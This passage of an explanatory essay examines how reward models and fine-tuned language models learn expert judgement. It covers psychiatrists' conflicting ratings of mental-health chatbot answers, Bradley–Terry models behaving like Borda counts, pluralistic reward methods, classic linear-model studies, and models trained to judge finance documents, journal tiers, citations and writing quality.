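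The psychiatrists' average scores show where this came from.

| | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boundaries and disclaimers** | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| **Empathy and validation** | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| **Severity of harm (5 = no foreseeable harm)** | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| **All eight factors** | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

On boundaries, A and C differed by 1.69 points on average. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4, which is too consistent to come from careless mistakes.

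Experts also disagreed widely where a bad answer could be most dangerous. Jafari and colleagues found that the three scores for an answer typically lay 0.60 points from their average for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Scores for answers about hallucinations varied about as much as those for suicide, but seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm.

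### Three clinical outlooks

In interviews after the rating, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Psychiatrist A checked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly lenient about the rest. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold answer as a failure if it made the user close the chat. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which are usually unavailable to a model, and therefore gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A required only that the answer suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

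Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies. The scores support this only in part. The researchers interpret psychiatrist C's high scores for harm as a sign that C saw more danger, but on their published scale a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If C followed the scale, C thought the answers were safer than the other two did. The psychiatrists also explained their scores afterwards, and people can be wrong about what guided their judgement, as in the shock experiments that Polanyi cited.

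The wording of the scale probably contributed too. A 2 for boundaries describes an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. No score fits an answer that only lacks the disclaimer, so A and C had to decide for themselves how to score it.

Ratings from three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can show that experts sometimes disagree this much, but not how often. The prompts were synthetic, and each psychiatrist saw a single answer without the patient's history, so they may have imagined different patients. They might agree more about a real patient whom all three had examined. The ICC also tends to be low when the answers are similar in quality, because there is little real difference for the judges to agree on. Some of the disagreement is only about how strictly to mark. If C marked every answer two points lower than A, they would still pick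 the same answer from every pair, so comparisons would hide that difference.

A second study of mental health chatbots found much better agreement. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and alpha was 0.77. The clinicians read whole conversations and filled in a form with 30 specific items. But they all worked for the same company, trained together and received feedback along the way.

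The form's scoring guide also settled some disputes in advance. A and C disagreed about how much it matters to remind users that they are talking to an AI. The guide classes omitting the reminder as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm, so the clinicians could agree on the score without deciding that question themselves. Even so, they were unanimous on only three quarters of the ratings. When two of them differed, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

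### What averaging does to a disagreement

If psychiatrist A scores an answer 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C scores it 2, the average is 3. On the scale, a 3 describes an answer with a partial disclaimer and slightly over-directive advice. Neither psychiatrist thought the answer fit that description, but a model trained on the average would learn that it did.

More judges would make the average steadier. If each psychiatrist's score differed from a shared standard by about one point at random, the average of 100 psychiatrists would differ from it by only about 0.1. The ICC for boundaries implies that the average of 32 psychiatrists would reach a reliability of 0.75 if they varied as these three did, so another panel of 32 would produce similar averages. But if half the profession thinks like A and half like C, both panels will average near 3, which matches neither group's judgement.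 If the next panel includes more psychiatrists like C, the average will fall even though the answers haven't changed.

A majority vote has a different drawback. It discards the minority's view, which makes a close call look like a clear one. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined labels that separate hateful posts from merely offensive ones. Its results suggest that a model trained on majority labels is most overconfident about the posts people disagree on. The study covered one dataset and one type of model, so the same may not hold for reward models.

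### How a reward model counts votes

Reward models usually learn from comparisons instead of scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats another, averaged over all the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and that judges see every pair of answers equally often.

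The rule can choose one answer when most judges prefer another. Suppose doctors compare three recommendations for a patient: full ventilation (X), a trial of ventilation for a few days (Y), and comfort care (Z). Sixty per cent rank X over Y over Z, and 40 per cent rank Y over Z over X.

| | Preferred to X | Preferred to Y | Preferred to Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X: full ventilation** | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
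| **Y: short trial** | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| **Z: comfort care** | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put Y highest, 0.31 points above X, although 60 per cent of the doctors prefer X to either alternative. The reward model therefore predicts that 58 per cent of doctors would choose Y over X, when only 40 per cent do. The calculation already assumes unlimited data, so recruiting more doctors from the same hospital would not correct the prediction.

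A committee might reasonably pick Y, because no doctor ranks it last, whereas 40 per cent rank X last. But nobody decided to use the rule that makes Y win. It came with the method of fitting the scores. The winner also depends on which answers the language model writes. If it never wrote Z, the doctors would compare only X and Y, and X would win by 60 to 40.

Judges who understand the rule can also manipulate it. If the majority falsely reported that they preferred Z to Y, Y's average would fall to 40 per cent and X would win.

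A vote also doesn't show how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and learns from its users' preferences. Most users are from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, even though poorer students badly need the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when comparisons leave out facts about the judges, such as family income, no method can always identify which answer is best on average, even with unlimited data.

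Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied another voting rule called *maximal lotteries*, which picks the answer that beats every other answer in a one-on-one majority vote, if there is one. Otherwise, it chooses at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative beats its choice on average. In the doctors' example, it picks X.

Gölz and colleagues compared the average satisfaction under each rule with the highest average possible. When each person makes only one comparison, every rule falls short in some cases. If people's choices are quite reliable (β = 10, with each person's satisfaction measured from 0 to 1), any rule can end up with only about a fifth of the achievable satisfaction. Maximal lotteries never does worse than that, but RLHF can do much worse, particularly when the developer keeps the policy close to its starting point.

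### When pooling works

Some disagreement is noise, and pooling judgements can remove it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the reward model ranks answers by their average value to the judges if the judges' errors are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. Doctors' errors would roughly fit this description if they all wanted the clearest explanation of a diagnosis but sometimes read too quickly.

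People's ratings can be very noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases in two public datasets where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of such pairs in one dataset and 36 per cent in the other. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, and zero to a reworded version.

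Someone who rates inconsistently has no settled view for a developer to preserve. But the less consistent people also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so their noise did not cancel out. Part of this link may come from the scale, since someone who gives nearly everything the top score has little room to be inconsistent. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent people, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They leave open whether removing these people would produce a better reward model.

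The simplest way to tell noise from real disagreement is to ask each judge some questions again. A developer can repeat a few items weeks later, reword them, or swap the order of the two answers. If a doctor disagrees with their own earlier choices about as often as with their colleagues, the disagreement is probably noise. If each doctor is consistent but the doctors still differ, more data won't resolve the disagreement. Jafari and colleagues could not run this check, because each psychiatrist rated each answer only once.

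Consistent judges may still interpret the same question differently. One might take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting, and as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, both would pass every test of consistency. The developer has to ask them what they understood by the word. If they agree once the question is clearer, the original wording caused the disagreement.

Experts can also differ over facts. A and B might both want a suicidal user to get help, but expect different numbers of people to leave the chat after a cold reply. Evidence about what users do next could settle that disagreement, but not one about how much risk of driving people away is acceptable in order to make the model's limits clear.

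### Methods that keep the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In the simplest version, it learns an average μ and a spread σ for every answer, and predicts that judges will prefer answer *a* to answer *b* with probability

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A wide spread suggests that judges value the answer differently for reasons the model has no access to.

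One test of the idea used a dataset in which some people had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The model was not told which instruction applied. For a model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, the text of the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores. For one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons, it explained 77 per cent. The figure fell to 53 per cent for a model trained on both, so the method had detected the conflict without being told which instruction each person had followed.

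The researchers then made the model cautious by judging each answer on nearly the lowest score in its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. The best cautious model did so 13 per cent of the time, with only a small loss of accuracy about helpfulness.

This kind of caution favours answers that nobody strongly rejects. It might favour reminding the user that they are talking to an AI, which C requires and A may not mind. It helps less with the patient who wants ventilation, because whichever recommendation the policy makes, some of the doctors will strongly reject it.

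Comparisons also don't fully determine how much the judges' opinions vary. If half the judges prefer each of two answers, the formula gives both answers the same average, whether the judges are nearly indifferent or strongly divided. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds rough labels for the quality of individual answers.

A developer can instead train several reward models, each with its own consistent ranking. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) do this so that the share of models that rank one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer it. In the doctors' example, one model with a weight of 60 per cent could rank X first and another, weighted 40 per cent, could rank Y first. Together they would reproduce every percentage in the table, which no single set of Bradley–Terry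 scores can do.

On four datasets, two to four such models matched people's votes better than any single model that always picks one side. This is a fairly weak test, since a single model that predicts percentages can also represent a split vote.

The models need not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose every comparison between three answers splits evenly. Half the judges may rank X over Y over Z and the other half the reverse, which makes Y everybody's second choice. But the votes would look the same if half ranked Y over X over Z and the other half the reverse, which makes X everybody's second choice. The developer can easily tell the two cases apart by recording who made each choice. Jafari and colleagues recommend methods such as jury learning, which predicts how each judge would vote and lets the developer choose whose votes count.

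A third approach is to tell the reward model which outlook to apply. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) describes each judge's values in a short text. These descriptions kept at least 70 per cent of the useful information in a judge's example ratings, and they were more informative than demographic details such as age or gender. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025), Jia, Song and colleagues trained a small reward model to choose between two answers according to a stated criterion, such as a preference for concise replies. It chose correctly 97 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for GPT-4.1. Ordinary reward models, which received no criterion, matched people's choices in similar data about 60 to 69 per cent of the time.

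These figures probably overstate how well the method would work with experts. GPT-4o read both answers and then wrote the criteria by suggesting why someone might prefer each one, so a criterion often nearly revealed the choice. A psychiatrist would have to describe their outlook before seeing the answers, and could put only part of it into words.

### Whose judgement to follow

A developer who has preserved all three psychiatrists' outlooks must still decide what the chatbot tells a suicidal user. Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use a set of models. The system can show several answers or combine them into one, choose the model that best fits the user's request, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight. Several answers may suit someone who wants career advice but could overwhelm someone in a crisis. Random choice would make the user's care depend on luck. Halpern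 and colleagues say a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues, but Jafari and colleagues warn that a refusal can harm a person in crisis.

Letting users choose an outlook respects their values, but they may not know which one would serve them best. Someone who wants to avoid treatment could pick the one that makes a treatment recommendation least likely.

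Developers can also choose which experts to give more weight. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a crisis hotline could favour experts whose approach suits its work. Developers of a general chatbot can't easily do this, because the next user might be curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger. Jafari and colleagues also recommend sending the most disputed cases to a human reviewer, though the reviewer's decisions will also reflect their own outlook.

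Choosing which experts to ask is a decision about values. Patients, carers and community health workers might judge the same answers differently from psychiatrists, and the psychiatrists' training doesn't settle how much their views should count. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research in which the trained model's behaviour depended on who the raters were and how developers handled their disagreements. Patients can object to the values in the intensive-care societies' procedure because it is public. Users of a chatbot can do the same only if its developer reports which experts it asked, how far they disagreed and whose view it followed.

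## How much tacit judgement models have learned from examples

Psychologists modelled experts' judgement with simple formulas long before anyone tried it with language models. They recorded clinicians' decisions, fitted a formula to them, and then checked both the formula and the clinicians against the facts.

### Formulas that beat the clinicians they copied

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed judgements that 29 clinical psychologists had made about 861 psychiatric patients. Each psychologist saw a patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores, choosing the weights that best matched that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses in the fitting.

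When Goldberg compared the predictions with the diagnoses, 86 per cent of the formulas did better than the psychologist they came from. The advantage was small. The formulas' predictions had an average correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists' (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72 per cent still did better than their psychologist.

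Goldberg's explanation was that people are inconsistent. A bored or tired psychologist may rate the same patient differently on another day, but a formula always gives the same answer. He used these equations:

formula's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ

psychologist's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + remainder

Here *R*ₑ is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum of the scores, and *G* measures how closely the psychologist's formula agrees with that sum. *R*ₛ measures how well the formula predicts the psychologist. The remainder is any sound judgement that a weighted sum can't express. On average *G* was 0.68 and *R*ₑ was 0.46, and their product, 0.31, is the formula's accuracy. *R*ₛ was 0.77, which reduces the psychologist's first term to 0.24, and the remainder adds back only about 0.05. So the psychologists had some insight that the formulas missed, but they gained less from it than they lost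 through inconsistency.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removes most of the noise. A formula fitted to that average did slightly worse than the average itself, 0.33 against 0.35.

Noise is only part of the explanation. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared the fitted formulas with formulas whose weights he and a colleague had drawn at random. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour.

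| What people predicted | The judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Psychosis or neurosis** | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| **Students' grades (judges in Illinois)** | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| **Students' grades (judges in Oregon)** | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| **Later ratings by teachers** | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better, and equal weights always did better. A formula can therefore beat an expert without capturing how much each cue matters to that expert. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, called such formulas "paramorphic". Dawes explains that a paramorphic model simulates a judge's decisions without describing the mental process behind them.

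Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and rated the overall severity of the disease. These ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the recorded features did. The chess masters in Michie's endgame study had similar trouble explaining how they combined features.

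The weights matter little when the cues mostly agree. Dawes compares two formulas that combine the same two cues, one counting the first cue double and the other counting the second double. If the cues are unrelated, the formulas' results still correlate at 0.80. The correlation falls as the cues conflict more, and reaches zero when the cues correlate at −0.8. In the empty cells of the doctors' table, prognosis and wishes always conflict, so a formula that counts prognosis double and one that counts wishes double would make opposite decisions about every patient. The weights represent the doctors' values, but most of the formulas' success came from cases where the weights hardly mattered.

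Dawes also describes a 1974 dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use. Two researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and ballistics experts then rated each bullet on how well it stopped an attacker, how badly it injured people and how much it endangered bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight these three factors, so the researchers suggested weighting them equally, and the city council accepted the bullet that came out best. The equal weights were a workable compromise between people's values, but they did not describe anyone's judgement.

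### Sorting documents for investors

Language models can read documents directly, so nobody has to turn them into scores first. In June 2026 the hedge fund Bridgewater and Thinking Machines, which sells a model-training service, published *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, which tests how well such models learn from investors on six tasks. Three require judging relevance, such as whether a news article matters to a senior investor or whether a central bank document indicates where interest rates are heading. The other three mainly involve finding where the standard text in a document or email begins or ends, which takes less of an investor's judgement.

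Investors found the tasks trivial but had trouble explaining how they decided. They marked an article about President Trump's claim to Greenland as irrelevant and an article about new tariffs on China as relevant, although both concern geopolitics and finance.

Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50 per cent accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. Investors then wrote fuller instructions and reframed some tasks. For example, they noticed that news of a small company's stock market launch is financially relevant but of little interest to an investor concerned with the whole economy, so they replaced two labels with three: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. Changes like this raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2 per cent. Automatic methods for improving the prompts did not raise accuracy further.

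Next, the researchers trained an open model, Qwen3-235B, on labelled documents. It reached 84.7 per cent, making about 30 per cent fewer mistakes than the best of the other models at less than a tenth of the cost per task. Thinking Machines attributes the gain to intuitions that experts cannot put into a prompt.

That may be right, but the investors' written instructions had already added about 25 percentage points. So much of what the plain prompts lacked was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people can describe if someone makes the effort. The labels then added 6.5 points over the best prompted model.

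Some of those 6.5 points came from better training methods. With a standard reinforcement learning method, Qwen reached only 73.5 per cent, less than the best prompted model. The researchers then changed how they mixed the tasks during training and how they updated the model, among other things. These changes raised average accuracy across all six tasks by 11 points, but a separate score for the three relevance tasks rose only from 89 to 93 per cent. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that much of the later improvement was in locating standard text.

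The researchers had first bought labels from non-experts, but many of the labels were wrong, so models trained on them did badly. To save the investors' time, the researchers trained a model on these labels, ran it on the same documents, and sent the investors only the cases where the model disagreed with the label. This catches occasional slips, but it would probably miss a mistake that the labellers made consistently, because the model would learn the mistake too and agree with the labels.

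Neither company reports how often two investors give the same document the same label, so it is hard to tell how good 84.7 per cent is. If investors agree with one another 85 per cent of the time, the model matches an investor's label about as often as another investor would, but if they agree 98 per cent of the time, it still makes many mistakes that an investor would not.

The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that the figures come from the companies' own evaluation and that both companies have something to sell. Bridgewater's version of the article, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, says the firm is building an "artificial investor" to match or exceed its human investors. The newest models in the comparison are ones such as GPT-5.4, and developers have since released newer ones.

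### Predicting which journal published an idea

Scientists have to decide which ideas deserve attention before anyone knows how they will turn out, and some researchers call this skill *scientific taste*. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tried to teach it to language models using records of which journals published which articles. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, without its methods, results, authors or journal. The model had to predict which of four prestige tiers the journal belonged to, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

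The researchers trained separate models for eight social sciences, using about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches per field. The accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology. All the test articles came out after June 2025.

In management, the researchers also gave the 120 test pitches to people and to the strongest general-purpose models.

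| Who or what judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| **Best fine-tuned model** | 59.2% |
| **Majority vote of 48 journal editors and board members** | 41.6% |
| **Majority vote of 174 junior researchers** | 40.8% |
| **Average individual editor or board member** | 36.2% |
| **Average of 11 general-purpose models** | 31.1% |

The majority votes exclude ties, so the editors' figure covers 89 pitches, while the model's covers all 120. Only about three editors voted on each pitch, but about 21 junior researchers did, and their majority did no better. Removing noise, which explained the advantage of Goldberg's formulas, therefore cannot explain the model's. The model had thousands of examples of what the journals published, while the people had to judge from the pitch and their own experience.

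The editors' agreement on the exact tier was also barely above chance, at 0.047. It was higher, at 0.307, on a measure that gives credit for choosing a nearby tier. They shared a rough sense of which ideas were better but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places.

The general-purpose models also had trouble with the boundaries between tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 per cent of the articles in a single tier, and six of the 11 models never used the lowest one. When Gong and colleagues asked instead which of two pitches came from the higher tier, three of these models were right 74 to 79 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on this task from 76.0 to 84.3 per cent. Much of the fine-tuned models' large lead on the four-tier test therefore probably came from learning where a field sets those boundaries.

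The fine-tuned models were more likely to be right when they were more confident, but the editors were not. Averaged across the eight fields, 94.6 per cent of the models' most confident tenth of predictions were correct. Gong and colleagues suggest using the models for clear cases and leaving uncertain ones to human reviewers.

Gong and colleagues argue that fine-tuning makes some of a field's collective tacit knowledge accessible to a machine. Their result suggests that published text contains traces of judgements formed in editorial offices, which bears on Collins and Thorne's doubts about language models. But a journal's prestige is an imperfect measure of an idea's merit, as the researchers say. The management articles also came from only 19 journals, so a model might predict prestige by learning which subjects and phrases each journal favours rather than by judging the ideas.

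The researchers reply that models without fine-tuning performed near chance, which they take as evidence against such surface cues. But fine-tuning could also teach a model which subjects a journal tends to publish, so this result doesn't rule those cues out.

### Predicting citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead. They collected about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited much more than the other. Their model, Scientific Judge, received both papers' titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and chose one. Reinforcement learning rewarded it whenever it chose the more cited paper.

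The researchers showed the model each test pair twice, once in each order, and counted an answer as correct only if it picked the right paper both times. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. The best version of Scientific Judge scored 82.7 per cent on 1,000 pairs, up from 69.7 per cent before training. GPT-5.4, the best general model they tested, scored 81.6 per cent.

A difference of 11 pairs in 1,000 is too small to show that either model is better. In computer science GPT-5.4 was ahead, 87.5 per cent to 83.5. More notably, training on citations brought a much smaller model level with GPT-5.4. The test also makes some of the gains look larger than they are. The smallest model scored 5.3 per cent before training, far below a coin toss, which suggests that it tended to pick the paper in the same position each time. Part of its rise to 61.9 per cent came from learning to give consistent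 answers.

Citations measure attention, which has many causes besides merit. In an example the researchers published, Scientific Judge compares two papers by publication date, topic relevance and "citation momentum". Those are sensible grounds for forecasting citations, but using them is different from judging whether a paper contains a real advance.

### From judging ideas to proposing them

Researchers with good taste also have to come up with ideas, so Tong and colleagues used a version of Scientific Judge as a reward model to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up. Three other language models preferred its proposals to those of the untrained version 81.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with a reward model that had never learned from citations, the new proposals were still preferred 73.0 per cent of the time,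 so learning from citations accounts for only a modest part of the improvement. No one carried out the proposed research to see whether it worked.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and had them write research proposals. They then checked how closely more than 90,000 of these proposals matched the papers that people published in 2026. Human researchers also pursue many different ideas, so the benchmark uses how closely the 2026 papers match one another as the human level.

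The models reached about 26 per cent of the human level in the literature they cited and 18 per cent in the ideas they proposed. Their proposals matched human papers much more often on the problem and the motivation than on the concrete approach or the research plan. Neither giving the models more information about the field nor generating up to 17 times as many proposals did much to close the gap.

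Most of the models' proposals that matched no human paper were probably weaker ideas rather than brilliant ones that everyone else had missed. Zhong and colleagues tested this by having experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which, and the unmatched proposals did worst. Overall, the experts rated the models' proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on their chances of success.

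These models were prompted and had no special training in taste, so the result doesn't show what fine-tuning could achieve. Some were small, cheap models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and larger ones might do better. The human researchers also had an advantage because they could react to developments in 2026 that were missing from the models' literature.

### Learning one researcher's taste

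Citations and journal tiers combine many people's judgements, which hides their disagreements. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the preferences of seven researchers in quantum algorithms from only 15 comparisons each.

Fifteen comparisons are too few to learn someone's taste from nothing. The method therefore starts from a model of what researchers in general prefer and adjusts it to the individual. It scores every proposal on the same six criteria, including novelty, generality and importance, and predicts that a researcher will prefer proposal *A* to proposal *B* if

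*w* · *x* + Σ *α*ᵣ*φ*ᵣ > 0

*x* lists the differences between the two proposals' scores, and *w* lists the weight this researcher gives each criterion. The first part is the kind of weighted sum Goldberg used. The second part adds rules that apply only in certain circumstances. Each *φ*ᵣ records whether a rule applies to *A*, to *B* or to both, and *α*ᵣ is how much the rule counts.

Suppose a researcher prefers novel proposals when they are widely applicable, but conventional ones for narrow problems. No single weight for novelty can express this, because it would have to be positive in one case and negative in the other. Fan and colleagues found that some researchers had opposite preferences about the same pair of proposals, and that conditional rules captured conflicts that new weights alone missed. They kept a rule only if it improved predictions of comparisons left out of the fitting,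 to limit the risk of inventing rules to fit a handful of answers. However, the test was small, with seven people and 15 comparisons each.

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected far more data from fewer people. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas written by language models, and the team trained a separate reward model on each researcher's ratings. The team also trained reward models on ratings by language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested how often each reward model ranked two ideas in the same order as each researcher did.

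| | Model trained on PhD 1 | Model trained on PhD 2 | Model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with PhD 1** | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% |
| **Agreement with PhD 2** | 74.6% | 80.0% | 45.8% |

Each researcher's own model predicted their choices best, but the other researcher's model was only 2 to 5 points behind, so most of what the models learned was common to both. The model trained on Claude's ratings predicted both researchers' choices at close to chance, which suggests that developers take a risk when they use a language model's preferences as a cheap replacement for an expert's.

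Gu and colleagues then trained models to write ideas that each of the two researchers would like. One researcher preferred these ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. These results could easily be due to chance, and GPT-4.1 is an old model.

### Recognising good writing

The models of scientific taste were tested on judgements much like the ones they learned from, but a general reward model is supposed to recognise a good answer of almost any kind, including good writing. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this with WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in genres such as fiction, poetry and advertising. They removed texts with serious errors so that a model could not pick the better one just by spotting mistakes. Trained annotators scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional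 effect, and a pair qualified only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text.

Standard reward models, which return a score without explanation, picked the preferred text 52.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The headline result for reward models that write out their reasoning first was 81.8 per cent, but the full results are less impressive.

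| Reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **Score only: AceMath 7B** | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| **Score only: RM-Mistral 7B** | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| **Score only: Skywork Llama 8B** | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| **Score only: Skywork Gemma 27B** | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| **Reasoning first: RM-R1 DeepSeek 7B** | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| **Reasoning first: RM-R1 DeepSeek 14B** | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| **Reasoning first: RM-R1 Qwen 7B** | 81.8% | 73.3% |

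Only one of the three reasoning models reached 81.8 per cent, and only in English. The average for all three in both languages is about 65 per cent. One of the score-only models, AceMath, was built for mathematics and would not be expected to judge poetry well. Its English results are also identical to Skywork Gemma's in seven of the eight genres, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. Leaving out AceMath and the suspect Gemma figure raises the score-only average to 54.9 per cent, which is still about ten points below the reasoning models' average, so the main finding still holds.

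The researchers say they matched the texts for length, but the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. This difference makes the score-only models' failure more surprising, since reward models often favour long answers. It also means the most successful model may have done well partly by favouring length.

Ying and colleagues emphasise that each model's accuracy varied greatly between genres. In Chinese, for example, AceMath was right 61.5 per cent of the time on role-playing texts but only 18.2 per cent on poetry. The poetry figure matches two correct answers out of 11, so the test probably included too few poems to draw conclusions about any one model.

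None of the standard reward models had been trained on these annotators' judgements, so the test shows only that learning people's general preferences does not automatically teach a model literary taste. A model might still learn this taste from enough examples, as other models learned to predict journal tiers.

### When written reasoning helps

Ying and colleagues' results give only weak support to their conclusion that judging subjective quality may require a model to reason before it decides. Two 7B reward models that both wrote out their reasoning scored 81.8 and 56.8 per cent in English, so something else must account for the difference, perhaps their training data. The researchers also asked 14 general models to choose between the texts, and those designed to reason at length did no better than the rest.

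Gong and colleagues found the opposite effect. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on the management pitches, having it write out its reasoning before choosing a tier. It reached 40.3 per cent, while models trained to give the tier directly reached 55.0 to 59.2. GPT-5.5, without special training, also did no better with extended reasoning than without it. They argue that putting an overall impression into words can make the judgement worse. This fits Polanyi's view that attending to individual cues disrupts skilled performance.

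The difference may also come from how the two models were trained. Direct fine-tuning gives the model the correct tier for every example. Reinforcement learning only scores the answers the model produces, so it may need many more examples. Gong and colleagues had 4,479 examples in management, while Tong and colleagues used about 160 times as many pairs to train Scientific Judge to reason about citations.

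The questions were also different. A model comparing two papers can list what distinguishes them, and some causes of citations, such as a fashionable topic, are easy to state. It is harder to argue from general principles that an idea belongs in a field's second tier instead of its third, because the boundary depends on convention. Tong and colleagues showed that a model can learn to predict citations well while writing out its reasons, but they did not report training a version of Scientific Judge without reasoning, so we can't tell whether the reasoning helped.

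Those written reasons may not determine the answer. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) had DeepSeek R1 rate literary passages from 1 to 10, then weakened one feature at a time. The model's reasoning included praise for the vocabulary, but simplifying the vocabulary lowered its scores by only 0.4 points on average, while simplifying the structure lowered them by 2.8. The test used only five passages, so it is a reason to be cautious about the written reasons more than a general finding.

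### Familiar cases and new ones

Fine-tuned models can predict experts' choices, or the results of those choices, in cases like the ones they trained on. It is less certain whether they would choose as an expert would in a new kind of case. The studies of scientific taste include several tests of this.

Some of the tests used a different period or field from the training data. Gong and colleagues trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles from after June 2025. It was right 46.7 per cent of the time, compared with 58.3 per cent for the same kind of model trained on recent articles. It put too many pitches in the top tier, probably because journals had become more selective. In other social sciences, models trained on management averaged at most 37.9 per cent, while models trained in those fields reached 55 to 85 per cent.

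Wording also affected the scores. When the researchers cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 per cent, but the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5 to 33.3 per cent. The smaller model had apparently relied much more on how the authors framed their ideas, which the original test could not show.

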